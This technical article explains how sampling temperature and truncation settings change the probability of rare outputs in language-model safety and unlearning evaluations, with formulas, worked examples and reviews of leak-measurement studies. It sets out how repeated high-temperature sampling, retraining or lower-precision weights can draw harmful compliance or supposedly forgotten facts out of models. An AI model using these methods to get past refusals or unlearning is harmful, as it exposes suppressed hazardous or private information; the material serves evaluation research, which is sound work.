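# Sampling temperature in safety and capability evaluation of language models, and the risks of setting it per prompt

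## Sampling temperature and what an evaluation measures

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Sampling temperature, written T, is a setting that controls how predictably the model chooses among those pieces. At a low temperature the model nearly always produces its most likely answer, and unlikely answers appear more often as the temperature rises. Anyone testing a model for safety or skill has to choose a temperature before collecting answers, and the choice affects the result. An answer that appears about once in 3,400 tries at one temperature can appear once in 13 at another, even though the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are identical. Which figure is right depends on what the tester wants to know.

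### From scores to text

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt, the model computes one score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A function known as the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the temperature enters just before it, as a number that divides every score. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, give the standard formula, in which z_i is the score of token i and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary:

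p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

At T = 1 the formula returns the model's own probabilities. Lowering T below 1 widens the gaps between scores and shifts probability toward the likelier tokens. Raising it above 1 has the opposite effect, and neither change alters the tokens' ranking by probability.

This section uses the example throughout of a model trained to forget the Harry Potter books and given the prompt "Harry Potter's best friend is". (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) illustrate their method with almost the same question in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*.) Suppose the next token can only be one of four, with invented scores of 5 for "Sam", 4 for "Jack", 1 for "Ron" (the true answer) and −1 for "seven" (nonsense). The probabilities of the next token are then as follows.

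| Setting | Sam | Jack | Ron | seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T = 0.5 | 88.1% | 11.9% | 0.03% | 0.0005% |
| T = 1 | 72.0% | 26.5% | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| T = 2 | 55.8% | 33.9% | 7.6% | 2.8% |
| T = 1, top-p 0.95 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 0 | 0 |
| T = 2, top-p 0.95 | 57.4% | 34.8% | 7.8% | 0 |

Greedy decoding always takes the most likely next token. It is the limit of sampling as T goes to 0, and most software decodes greedily when the temperature is set to zero. In the example, greedy decoding yields "Sam" every time, so repeating the prompt would never produce "Ron".

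The last two rows add truncation, which removes unlikely tokens. Top-p sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and rescales the probabilities of those it kept. At T = 1, "Sam" and "Jack" together hold 98.5% of the probability, so a top-p of 0.95 removes "Ron". At T = 2 they hold only 89.7%, so "Ron" stays in (in software that applies the temperature before it truncates). Top-k sampling instead keeps a fixed number of tokens; with k = 2 it would remove "Ron" at every temperature. Holtzman and colleagues found that text sampled from the full distribution of GPT-2, an early language model, drifted into incoherence, and they attributed this to the tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together come up too often. Truncation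 prevents this by removing those tokens, but it also removes the rare answers that an evaluator may be looking for.

After the software picks a token, it adds the token to the text, and the model computes new scores for the next position. The output distribution gives the probability of every possible complete response to a prompt under stated sampling settings, and its tail consists of the responses that are individually unlikely. The number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length, so evaluators cannot list them all and draw samples instead. For the same reason, software applies the temperature to one token at a time rather than to whole answers. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, point out that the two procedures give different results, and that raising a token-by-token temperature can sometimes narrow the spread of complete answers.

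A single early token can determine a whole answer. For example, after "Ron", the next token is almost certain to be "Weasley". *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in models trained to forget. Greedy decoding never produced the first token of a suppressed fact, but once sampling did, the model gave the remaining tokens high probability.

"Temperature scaling" can also mean a method for correcting overconfident classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs such as photographs into categories. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) made this method popular. It uses labelled examples to find the one value of T at which the classifier's stated confidence best matches how often it is right. In one image-sorting test, this cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 16.5% to 1.3%. Accuracy stays the same because the classifier's top choice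 doesn't change. The formula is identical to the one above, but T is learned from data, while in text generation a person usually sets it by hand and it changes which words come out. Here "temperature" always means the sampling control.

### Refusals, unlearning and judges

Much of the evidence on temperature and rare outputs comes from two kinds of safety test. One examines refusals, in which a model declines a request, typically because its developers trained it to decline harmful ones. The rare output in these tests is a harmful answer from a model that nearly always refuses.

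The other kind examines unlearning, which means training a model to stop producing chosen information while keeping its other abilities. Developers may want to remove private data, copyrighted text or instructions for making weapons. The forget set holds the data that the model should unlearn, and the retain set holds data on which it should still perform well. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) describes a common test bed called TOFU, which has profiles of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers each. Because these authors do not exist, a model can learn about them only by training on the profiles. It must then forget 2, 10 or 20 of them and remember the others. The rare output in this test is a fact that the model was trained to forget.

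Reisizadeh and colleagues give an example from a benchmark built on news articles. One question is which number will replace bus route 666 to Hel, in Poland; the answer is 669. After unlearning with one method, the model gave a stock disclaimer about external websites under greedy decoding, which looks like successful forgetting. But the most revealing of 64 answers sampled at the low temperature of 0.2 contained 669.

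Reading tens of thousands of answers by hand is impractical, so evaluators rely on a judge, a classifier or language model that labels each response. The labels depend on conventions such as the cut-off for harm. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge that scores answers from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25 and counts 0.75 and above as harmful; a lower cut-off could only raise the measured rate. Judges also make mistakes, which can outnumber the real cases when the outcome is rare. In *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025), two language models sorted responses into refusal, partial compliance and full compliance. They agreed on 89.1% of labels, but most of the responses were refusals, so two judges would often agree by chance. The kappa statistic, which discounts chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect,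 was only 0.62. The share of prompts to a Llama model that received differing labels across 20 sampling configurations was 32% with one judge and 27.3% with the other.

### Why one answer per prompt is not enough

Many safety benchmarks collect a single answer to each prompt, which rarely reveals whether a particular prompt can produce a rare answer. In the Harry Potter example, at T = 1 without truncation, "Ron" is absent from a single sample 98.7% of the time and from all of 64 samples 43% of the time. Angell and colleagues describe two ways to widen a test's search for problems, which are to cover more inputs or to cover more of the outputs that a model may give to one input. Benchmarks have mostly grown by adding inputs.

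Sampling one answer to each of 1,000 prompts gives a fair estimate of the average rate of harm across those prompts, but it cannot show which prompts carry the risk. If the rate is one in a million, the sample will almost certainly contain no harmful answers. That rate still matters for a popular product. Angell and colleagues calculate that a million queries a day at that risk would yield one harmful answer a day on average.

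Setting the temperature to zero does not make a single answer trustworthy either. It removes the randomness of sampling, so the evaluation no longer shows the rarer answers the model could give. Some variation remains because graphics processors can round the same calculation differently from run to run. Larsen found that between 4.9% and 12% of prompts, depending on the model, changed label across five runs at temperature zero, although the judge caused some of those changes.

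### Three target quantities

An evaluator therefore has to decide what the result should estimate, called the target quantity, before choosing a temperature. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, puts this decision first and asks evaluators to document and justify their temperature and top-p. The guidance mainly covers capability tests and leaves out safeguard tests, but its reasoning also applies to them. It recommends scoring every model under comparison the same way, but generation settings may vary with the evaluation's goal.

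An evaluation can measure the behaviour of the deployed system, meaning the outputs its users receive. If a company serves the Harry Potter model at T = 1 with a top-p of 0.95, the chance that the answer begins with "Ron" is exactly zero, and a tester who copies those settings will correctly report zero. Testing at T = 2 without truncation would give 7.6%, which is correct for those settings but not for the system the company serves. If customers can change the temperature themselves, the tester has to cover the range of settings available to them.

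Despite that zero, the model's weights may still hold information about Ron, and methods other than sampling often reveal it better. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, gave a simulated attacker some of the supposedly deleted facts and let the attacker train the model further on them. Accuracy on other deleted facts, which nobody could guess from the first batch, returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that emphasising relevant keywords in the prompt can revive much of the "forgotten" material. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) cites findings that storing the weights at lower precision brings back deleted knowledge, and tests its own method for this effect. At lower precision, the score for remembered facts rose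 by 9.4 points on news articles but fell by 5.4 points on books.

Raising the temperature is a poor way to search a model's weights for knowledge, because all tokens approach equal probability as T grows. In the four-token example, "Ron" would climb towards 25% even in a model that had never seen the books. It is better to sample at T = 1 without truncation, where the sampled rate reflects the model's own probabilities, and to compare that rate with the rate in a model that never trained on the material. The comparison matters for the bus question because one of the 64 answers that Reisizadeh and colleagues sampled from a model trained without the article also contained 669. The question mentions route 666, so the right number is not hard to get by chance, and one success in many tries could reflect either memory or a lucky guess.

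A deliberate stress test instead measures whether a determined tester can bring the answer out within a stated budget, and a high temperature is legitimate for this purpose. With 64 samples at T = 2 and no truncation, the chance that at least one answer begins with "Ron" is 99%, compared with 57% at T = 1. The result applies to that temperature and number of samples. It is little guide to what happens with ordinary users, who do not ask the same question 64 times and may have no way of recognising the right answer among the wrong ones. Raising the temperature also makes nonsense more likely. Between T = 1 and T = 2, the probability of "Ron" rises about sixfold, but that of "seven" rises about sixteenfold, and in a long answer nonsense can appear at any token.

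Researchers sometimes conflate these quantities. Scholten and colleagues say a good measure of unlearning must both reflect practical leakage risk and detect residual information in the model. No single number could do both in the Harry Potter example, where the practical risk is zero but the model still contains the information.

An evaluation can under-represent or over-represent an outcome only relative to a named target quantity. It under-represents the outcome when its settings push the expected result below the true value of that quantity, and over-represents it when they push the expected result above that value. Taking more samples reduces the error due to chance in a small sample, but it does not correct an error caused by the settings. The 1.3% measured at T = 1 without truncation over-represents "Ron" relative to the deployed system, where the rate is zero, and under-represents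 it relative to a stress test at T = 2, where the rate is 7.6%.

### Fixed temperatures and per-prompt rules

Most evaluations use the same temperature for every prompt. A per-prompt temperature rule instead chooses the temperature separately for each prompt, based on either the prompt or the model's response to it. A rule might raise the temperature where the model looks very sure of its answer, in the hope of finding other answers with fewer samples. It might also lower the temperature when the model is confident. To protect against leaks, Scholten and colleagues propose switching to greedy decoding when the probability of the most likely token at each step, averaged over the response, passes a threshold. At a fixed temperature, a difference between two prompts' results reflects the prompts, the model and chance, but a per-prompt rule may also contribute to the difference.

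## Mathematical analysis: how temperature changes the probability of rare outputs

Setting temperature per prompt makes sense only if the temperature that makes rare answers most likely differs between prompts. It does, and the softmax formula alone shows why, because it determines how every token's probability changes with T.

### The formula and its derivative

A token's log-probability at T = 1 equals its score minus a constant shared by the whole vocabulary, and that constant cancels when the softmax divides by the sum. Mattei and Loureiro use this to write the probabilities at any temperature without reference to scores:

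p_T(i) = p_i^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T)

Here p_i is the probability of token i at T = 1, and p_T(i) is its probability at temperature T. The formula raises every probability to the power 1/T, then divides by the sum of the results so that they add up to 1. Before the division, T = 0.5 squares the probabilities, which turns 0.9 into 0.81 but 0.001 into a millionth. T = 2 takes square roots, which turns 0.001 into about 0.03.

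Whether a token gains or loses overall also depends on the division. Write S(T) for the sum in the denominator and take natural logarithms:

log p_T(i) = (1/T) log p_i − log S(T)

As T rises, the first term changes at the rate −log p_i / T². The second changes at the rate E_T[log p] / T², where E_T[log p] is the average log-probability of a token: each token's log-probability at T = 1, weighted by how often the token comes up at temperature T. Adding the two gives

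d log p_T(i) / dT = (E_T[log p] − log p_i) / T²

*Automatic Calibration for Membership Inference Attack on Large Language Models* (2025), a paper on detecting whether a text was in a model's training data, derives the same expression in terms of scores.

A rare output therefore gains probability only while its log-probability is below the current average. That average falls as T rises, at a rate equal to the variance of the log-probabilities divided by T², because less likely tokens come up more often. Once the average drops below a token's log-probability, that token loses probability at every higher temperature. The most likely token loses probability as soon as T rises above zero. Every other token starts near zero probability at very low temperatures and rises, and many then peak and decline. The temperature at which a token peaks depends on its probability and those of all the other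 tokens in the vocabulary.

Evaluators usually care about a class of answers, such as all harmful ones, rather than a single token. *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?* (Jeong, 2026) gives the corresponding rule for a class, which replaces log p_i with the average log-probability within the class. The class gains probability as temperature rises, as long as its members are, on average, less likely than the outputs the model produces at the current temperature.

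### A worked example

Suppose a model receives a harmful request and its first token determines whether it refuses, complies or produces nonsense. At T = 1, refusal has probability 0.989 and compliance has probability 0.001. The remaining 0.01 is split evenly among 10,000 nonsense tokens, each with probability 0.000001. The last column gives the probability of at least one compliant answer in 1,000 samples.

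| T | Refusal | Compliance | All nonsense | Average log-probability | Compliance in 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.999999 | 0.000001 | 0.00000001 | −0.01 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 0.99992 | 0.00005 | 0.00003 | −0.01 | 5% |
| 1 | 0.989 | 0.001 | 0.010 | −0.16 | 63% |
| 1.5 | 0.496 | 0.005 | 0.499 | −6.94 | 99% |
| 2 | 0.090 | 0.003 | 0.907 | −12.55 | 94% |

The log-probability of compliance at T = 1 is −6.91. The average log-probability at T = 1 is far higher, so the probability of compliance rises steeply with temperature, from 0.001 at T = 1 to 0.0018 at T = 1.1. The average falls to −6.91 just below T = 1.5, where the probability of compliance peaks at 0.005. At T = 2, nonsense has 91% of the probability because there are 10,000 nonsense tokens, even though each is still about 30 times less likely than compliance.

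The effect is lopsided. Raising the temperature can multiply the compliance rate by five at most, while lowering it to 0.7 divides the rate by 19 and lowering it to 0.5 divides it by almost 1,000. (A tester who wants the rate at T = 1 can still sample at a higher temperature and reweight the answers afterwards.)

Real models have tails longer than 10,000 nonsense tokens. In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) examined one point in a story by Llama-3.1-8B and found that covering 90% of the probability took 4 of the model's roughly 128,000 tokens at T = 1 and 51,845 at T = 2. *Top-nσ* (2024) offers an explanation. The scores of the vast majority of tokens follow a bell curve, which the paper treats as noise, partly because a model cannot give an irrelevant token a score of minus infinity. At high temperatures these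 tokens together outweigh the sensible ones.

### Repeated samples

If an answer has probability p in one sample, the chance that it appears at least once in k independent samples is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With k = 1,000, about 63% of prompts like this one would produce compliance at least once at T = 1, and about 5% at T = 0.7. Reaching 63% at T = 0.7 would take about 19,000 samples per prompt.

For a single prompt, the best temperature is the same for any number of samples, k. The chance of at least one success always rises with p, the chance that each sample succeeds, so the temperature that maximises p maximises both. Jeong credits this observation to *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025). It seems to conflict with the common finding that benchmark pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct, is often highest at a low temperature for one attempt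 and at a higher temperature for many.

Jeong resolves the conflict by averaging over tasks that respond differently to temperature. In one of his invented examples, half the tasks are easy, with a success rate of 0.60 − 0.30T, and half are hard, with a success rate of 0.25 + 0.15T, for T between 0 and 1. With one attempt, the loss on the easy tasks outweighs the gain on the hard ones, so T = 0 is best. With many attempts, the easy tasks are nearly always solved anyway, so the score depends mainly on the hard ones. The best temperature rises to 0.32 for 3 attempts, 0.54 for 5 and 0.67 for 10. The trend reverses in a different mix, where a fifth of the tasks succeed at a rate of 0.7 − 0.6T and the rest at 0.2 + 0.6T. The best temperature is then 1 for one attempt and falls towards 0.42 as attempts increase. The best fixed temperature for a benchmark is therefore a compromise among its prompts,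 and it changes with the number of samples.

### Truncation

Truncation can make a rare output impossible to sample. At T = 1, the refusal token has probability 0.989. With a top-p of 0.9, it is the only token left, so compliance has probability zero. The chance of seeing compliance at least once in k samples is then 1 − (1 − 0)^k, which is zero for every k, even though the model gives compliance a nonzero probability before truncation.

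Such zeros are common. Roush and colleagues logged ten models at T = 1 and found that a top-p of 0.9 kept a median of two tokens per step. When only two tokens are kept, the model cannot produce a rare answer that starts with the third most likely token, however much probability it would give to the rest of that answer. This helps to explain why top-p affected leakage more than temperature did in the unlearning tests by Reisizadeh and colleagues.

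Above T = 1, the result depends on whether the program applies temperature or truncation first. HuggingFace, vLLM and SGLang, three common packages for running models, apply temperature first by default, while llama.cpp truncates first. If truncation comes first, compliance stays at zero at every temperature. If temperature comes first, the refusal's share drops below 0.9 at about T = 1.2, and compliance jumps from zero to 0.003. Two testers could both report "T = 1.5, top-p 0.9" and get compliance rates of zero and 0.0055.

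With other truncation rules, the jump happens at a different temperature or not at all. Min-p keeps tokens whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's. With that fraction at 0.1 and the temperature applied first, compliance has zero probability until about T = 3, where it jumps to 9%. Top-nσ keeps tokens whose scores lie within a set number of standard deviations of the highest score. Temperature scales the distances between scores and the standard deviation by the same factor, so the same tokens survive at every temperature. In the example, a cut-off of one standard deviation would leave only the refusal.

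A rule that happens to keep compliance and drop the nonsense, as top-k with k = 2 does here, has the opposite effect. Without nonsense taking up probability, the probability of compliance no longer peaks at T = 1.5. It reaches 3% at T = 2 and keeps rising towards 50% as T increases.

### Answers longer than one token

An answer can run to hundreds of tokens, and software applies the temperature at each one. The log-probability of the whole answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so its derivative is the sum of the expression above over all positions. A higher temperature can raise the probability of the answer's token at one position and lower it at the next.

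Suppose a usable harmful answer needs 100 more tokens after its compliant opening. Each has probability 0.99 at T = 1, and the other 0.01 again goes to 10,000 nonsense tokens. The chance of the opening and all 100 tokens is 0.00037 at T = 1. At T = 1.1 the opening is almost twice as likely, but the chance of the whole answer falls to 0.00006. The chance of the whole answer peaks near T = 0.95, although that of the opening alone peaks near 1.5. If the answer needed fewer than about 49 such tokens, some temperature above 1 would still make it more likely. This calculation requires every token to be correct, while a judge may forgive a few stray words. Still, it is consistent with the evidence on longer text, as *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* reports that temperatures just above 1 often make text unintelligible. Raising the temperature reduces the chance of completing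 the answer less when the later tokens are closer to certain, as in the unlearned models of Reisizadeh and colleagues, where one unlikely token made the rest of a forgotten fact very probable.

Tyagi, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026), in *Surprise Masking*, a study of how to keep private data out of training, write the general formula for a text w:

log p_T(w) = (1/T) log p(w) − Σ_s log Z_s(T)

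Z_s(T) is the softmax denominator at step s, given the preceding text. The first term depends only on the text's probability at T = 1, but the second depends on all the alternatives at every step. A text's probability at T = 1 is therefore not enough to calculate its probability at any other temperature.

The second term also makes ordinary temperature different from the similar-sounding operation of raising the probability of each complete answer to the power 1/T and rescaling once at the end. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that the two give the same probabilities only if the product of the step-by-step denominators is the same for every possible answer, which will hardly ever be true for a real model.

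A two-step example shows how much they can differ. A model opens with "No" 45% of the time and always finishes the same way. The other 55% of the time, it opens with "Well" and then picks one of two endings with equal probability.

| Complete answer | Model's own probability | Token-level, T = 0.25 | Whole answers to the power 4 | Token-level, T = 2 | Whole answers to the power 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
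| "No" and its ending | 45% | 30.9% | 78.2% | 47.5% | 39.0% |
| "Well" and ending 1 | 27.5% | 34.5% | 10.9% | 26.3% | 30.5% |
| "Well" and ending 2 | 27.5% | 34.5% | 10.9% | 26.3% | 30.5% |

The most likely complete answer begins with "No". Raising the probabilities of whole answers to the fourth power favours it, as one would expect from a lower temperature. Token-level sampling at T = 0.25 makes it the least likely of the three, because the first step uses only the 45% and 55% probabilities and ignores the split that follows "Well". Greedy decoding would never produce the "No" answer, so an answer's absence under greedy decoding does not show that it is less likely than the one that appeared.

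The example adapts one from Karan and Du's *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), whose probabilities add up to 0.90 instead of 1. They explain the difference between the two methods as a sum of powers versus a power of sums. The whole-answer method raises the probability of each continuation to a power and then adds the results, which favors a first token with one very likely continuation. Token-level temperature adds the probabilities first and then raises the total to the power, which favors a first token with many less likely continuations. A later paper with the same main title, *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), shows that, for some probabilities, token-level sampling can choose a token with one very likely continuation arbitrarily rarely even though the whole-answer method prefers it.

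Step-by-step rescaling also explains how a higher temperature can narrow the spread of answers. Mattei and Loureiro construct an example in which the first token is a 51–49 choice. The slightly likelier option leads to another near coin flip, and the other leads to an almost certain second token. Over part of the temperature range, raising T increases the share of answers that take the second, more predictable option.

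*Long Horizon Temperature Scaling* (2023) calls token-level temperature scaling "myopic" and trains models to approximate scaling over the whole answer. Karan and Du approximate whole-answer scaling without training. Their program writes a block of text, then repeatedly picks a random earlier point, rewrites everything after it, and accepts or rejects the rewrite according to how likely the old and new texts are under the model. With a power of 4, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 500 mathematics problems to 74.8%, compared with 69.0% for low-temperature sampling and 49.6% for ordinary sampling. They estimate that it generates almost nine times as many tokens.

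The methods certainly differ mathematically, but the practical gain does not carry over to every model and test, so it has to be measured. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied the method to Qwen3-4B-Base. On 90 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the method scored 10.0%, the same as ordinary sampling at T = 0.6. On 30 newer problems it scored 13.8%, against 9.6% for ordinary sampling, but greedy decoding reached 13.3% with a fraction of the computation.

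### Why no single temperature suits every prompt

The three prompts in the table below have the same harmful rate at T = 1. The first is the worked example. The second has the same refusal probability, 0.989, and the same nonsense, but its compliance is split among 100 openings with a probability of 0.00001 each. The third is an open-ended request, such as one for a story, with one harmful opening at 0.001 and 10,000 harmless openings that share the remaining 0.999 equally.

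| Prompt | T = 0.7 | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One compliant opening | 0.00005 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.003 |
| 100 compliant openings | 0.000007 | 0.001 | 0.023 | 0.028 |
| Open-ended request | 0.0027 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.0003 |

Splitting compliance among many wordings makes it more sensitive to temperature in both directions and moves its peak from about 1.5 to about 1.8. With the open-ended prompt, the harmful opening is rare but still more likely than any single harmless opening, so it lies above the average and raising the temperature only lowers its probability. A tester who draws 1,000 samples at T = 0.7 has a 93% chance of seeing harm from the open-ended prompt and a 5% chance from the first prompt. At T = 1.5, the chances are 37% and 99%.

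A temperature that makes one rare output more likely can make another less likely. A tester with a fixed budget therefore has a reason to adapt T to each prompt, sampling near the temperature at which that prompt's rare answer is most probable.

The peak depends on the log-probability of an answer the tester has not yet found. A rule for setting the temperature must therefore estimate the peak from something observable, usually confidence, the probability of the most likely token. Confidence separates the open-ended prompt (0.001) from the other two (0.989) and indicates the right direction to adjust the temperature for each. But it doesn't distinguish between those two, whose compliance rates differ almost tenfold at T = 2. It also doesn't account for the length of the answer, which moved the peak from 1.5 to 0.95 in the earlier example.

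### Limits of the analysis

The formula is exact for sampling without truncation, but it takes the probabilities at T = 1 as given. It cannot predict how likely a given model is to comply with a given request, or how its compliance divides among wordings. The probabilities in the tail matter most here, and *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) notes that a model's estimates are least reliable there. In its tests, sensitivity to temperature also differed by model.

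The example also treats a refusal as a single token, which makes refusals look far too fragile. It predicts that only 9% of answers at T = 2 would be refusals. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) sampled seven models at T = 2 on prompts they refuse under greedy decoding, and 84% to 98% of the answers were still refusals, depending on the model and the set of prompts. Those models ran with truncation, though, and the example also gives 97% refusals once top-k removes the nonsense. Real models can also refuse in more than one way. For one of the seven, 43% of the samples departed from the greedy wording within four tokens, and about half of those still refused in other words.

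Finally, the calculations for repeated samples assume that the judge makes no mistakes. At T = 0.7, where about 1 answer in 19,000 complies, a judge that wrongly flags 1 refusal in 1,000 would raise about 19 false alarms for each answer that complies.

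## Repeated-sampling experiments on models trained to forget

Unlearning benchmarks usually collect one greedy answer to each question, so a model passes if its most likely answer leaves out the forgotten fact. Scholten et al. and Reisizadeh et al. drew hundreds of answers per question and found that models that seem to have forgotten a fact under greedy decoding often state it in some of the sampled answers. It is hard to tell how much of this is memory, because a model that never saw the material also answers many questions correctly if given enough tries.

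### Leaks that greedy decoding misses

The clearest test by Scholten and colleagues used a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. Each question came with a keyword, and any answer containing it counted as a leak. Under greedy decoding, the model appeared to have forgotten the books. The team then sampled 1,024 answers per question with a top-p of 0.9 and calculated an upper bound on the chance that the next answer would leak. For 38% of the questions, the bound was above 10%.

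With 1,024 samples per question, the upper bound passes 10% only if about 80 or more answers contain the keyword. So for more than a third of the questions, the keyword appeared in roughly 8% or more of the answers, and the high bounds are not just a result of drawing too few samples. Some of those answers may be lucky guesses, since the team did not test the same questions on a model that had never been trained on the books.

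On TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, they tested a small model, Phi-1.5. For one question, pairs of unlearning methods had identical greedy scores but very different spreads of sampled scores. With two of the methods, the average sampled score matched the greedy score, but the scores of individual answers varied considerably. This evidence is weaker than the Harry Potter result because the score was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words an answer shares, in order, with the correct one. In an example from Reisizadeh and colleagues, an answer that said an author of historical fiction writes fantasy scored 0.8 out of 1 because the rest of the sentence was right.

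Sampling also recovers answers from newer and larger models. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six unlearning methods on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. One of the methods, negative preference optimisation (NPO), penalises the model for giving the forget set's answers a higher probability than it did before unlearning. On direct questions, plain sampling recovered 49.2%, 29.8% and 39.0% of the knowledge that NPO had apparently removed from the three models. Across all six methods, the figure ranged from 4.0% to 96.0%.

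Sampling did not recover everything in the NPO models' weights. Qian and colleagues recovered more, between 82% and 87%, when they stored those weights at lower precision. For RMU, a method that scrambles the model's internal representation of the forget set, sampling recovered more than lower precision did on all three models.

### What a clean run of samples can prove

The bound in the Harry Potter test is a 1934 method by the statisticians Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson. It applies when each answer either leaks or does not. The evaluator first picks α, the acceptable chance that the bound is wrong, which Scholten and colleagues set at 0.01. The bound is then the highest leak probability at which so few leaks would still occur with probability α. For S leaks in n samples, it equals the (1 − α) quantile of a beta distribution with parameters S + 1 and n − S. If there are no leaks, this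 simplifies to

upper bound = 1 − α^(1/n)

If all 1,024 sampled answers are clean, the upper bound on the leak rate at α = 0.01 is 0.45%, because a model with that leak rate would give 1,024 clean answers only 1% of the time. A bound of 0.1% would require about 4,600 clean answers.

Many scores are graded rather than yes-or-no, and for these the team uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality. It limits how far the distribution of scores in a sample is likely to stray from the true distribution. The chance that the next answer scores above some threshold is at most the share of sampled answers above it plus a margin:

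ε = √( ln(1/α) / 2n )

For the same n and α, the margin is 4.7%. It applies whatever the sample contains, so an evaluator cannot certify a leak rate below 4.7% even if all 1,024 answers are clean. Reducing the margin to 0.45% would take about 114,000 samples. But the bound holds for every threshold at once, so the evaluator can choose a threshold after seeing the scores. An evaluator who fixes the threshold in advance can count the answers above it and use the tighter Clopper–Pearson bound.

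Both bounds cover one question at a time. If an evaluator calculates 400 bounds with α = 0.01, as many as four could be wrong on average. To be 99% sure that all 400 are correct, the evaluator can divide α by 400, which raises the Clopper–Pearson bound for a clean run from 0.45% to 1.03%.

Each bound also holds only for the sampling settings that produced the answers. In the earlier four-token example, a top-p of 0.9 at T = 1 removes "Ron", so 1,024 samples would contain no leaks and the bound would be 0.45%. That bound is correct for those settings, where the true leak rate is zero, but without truncation the rate is 1.3%, almost three times the bound. Scholten and colleagues used a top-p of 0.9 throughout, so their bounds do not cover a system that samples from the full distribution. The settings in their appendix do not include a temperature, which readers would need to know where the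 bounds apply. They also note that their results cover only fixed inputs, so a reworded question needs a new test.

### How leak@k works

Reisizadeh and colleagues measure how much a model leaks when someone asks it the same question many times, which an evaluator cannot read directly from a bound on the next answer. They use leak@k, the expected score of the most revealing of k sampled answers. If each answer scores either 0 or 1, leak@k is the chance that at least one of the k answers leaks, averaged over the questions.

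The obvious way to estimate it is to draw k answers and record the highest score. This is right on average but noisy. The team instead drew n = 200 answers to each question and averaged over every possible set of k answers among them. If c of the n answers leak, the estimate is

leak@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The fraction is the share of those sets that contain no leak. The estimator is unbiased because every set of k is itself a fair draw of k answers, and averaging over all of them removes the luck of picking one set. For graded scores, the team applies the same formula at each score threshold and integrates the results.

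Suppose 2 of the 200 answers leak. The estimate is 1% for k = 1, 54% for k = 64 and 87% for k = 128. A single leak gives 64% at k = 128, so one wrong label from the judge can greatly change a question's score. If a judge wrongly flagged 1 answer in 1,000, leak@128 would be about 12% for a model that never leaked. Random noise matters less once scores are averaged over hundreds of questions. When the team repeated the whole TOFU evaluation 25 times for one model, the standard deviation was only 0.001 at k = 1 and 0.007 at k = 128. But repeating an evaluation does not correct a mistake the judge makes every time.

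The study covered three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Material to forget | Model | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | 20 invented authors (400 questions) | Llama-3.2-1B | Whether the answer implies the correct one (0 or 1) |
| MUSE-News | BBC news articles (100 questions) | Llama-2-7B | Share of the correct answer's words that appear, in order |
| WMDP | Hazardous biology | Zephyr-7B | Multiple-choice accuracy, plus a language-model judge for free text |

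The team tested representative combinations of temperature and top-p, with each set to 0, 0.2, 0.8 or 1.0, and tested one NPO model on a finer grid. No temperature was above 1.

Looking at the most revealing of several answers can uncover changes that an average hides. On TOFU, the NPO model leaked on 19.0% of questions under greedy decoding, and 20.5% of its sampled answers leaked at T = 1 without truncation. These rates are similar, but the leaks were distributed differently across questions. Questions that did not leak under greedy decoding leaked in 10.7% of samples, while those that did leak under greedy decoding leaked in 62.4%. A user with one try is about equally likely, on average, to get a leak either way, but with sampling, a user with many tries can extract facts that greedy decoding would never have revealed.

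### Why top-p mattered more than temperature

On TOFU, leakage barely grew with k at T = 1 when top-p was 0.2, but it rose clearly at T = 0.2 without truncation. Both settings affected the results on MUSE-News, but top-p had more influence than temperature there and for an RMU model on WMDP. Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that top-p is the main driver of leakage and that temperature amplifies it.

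The difference arises because truncation removes tokens, while a low temperature only makes them rarer. With a top-p of 0.2, only the top token remains whenever its probability is at least 20%, so sampling is close to greedy decoding at any temperature in the study. Suppose the first token of a wrong answer has probability 0.6 and the first token of the forgotten fact has 0.3. At T = 0.2, the softmax formula raises this ratio of 2 to the fifth power, making the wrong token 32 times as likely. The forgotten fact's token still comes up about 3% of the time, so 128 samples have a 98% chance of including it at least once. With a top-p of 0.2, that chance is zero because the token is removed before sampling.

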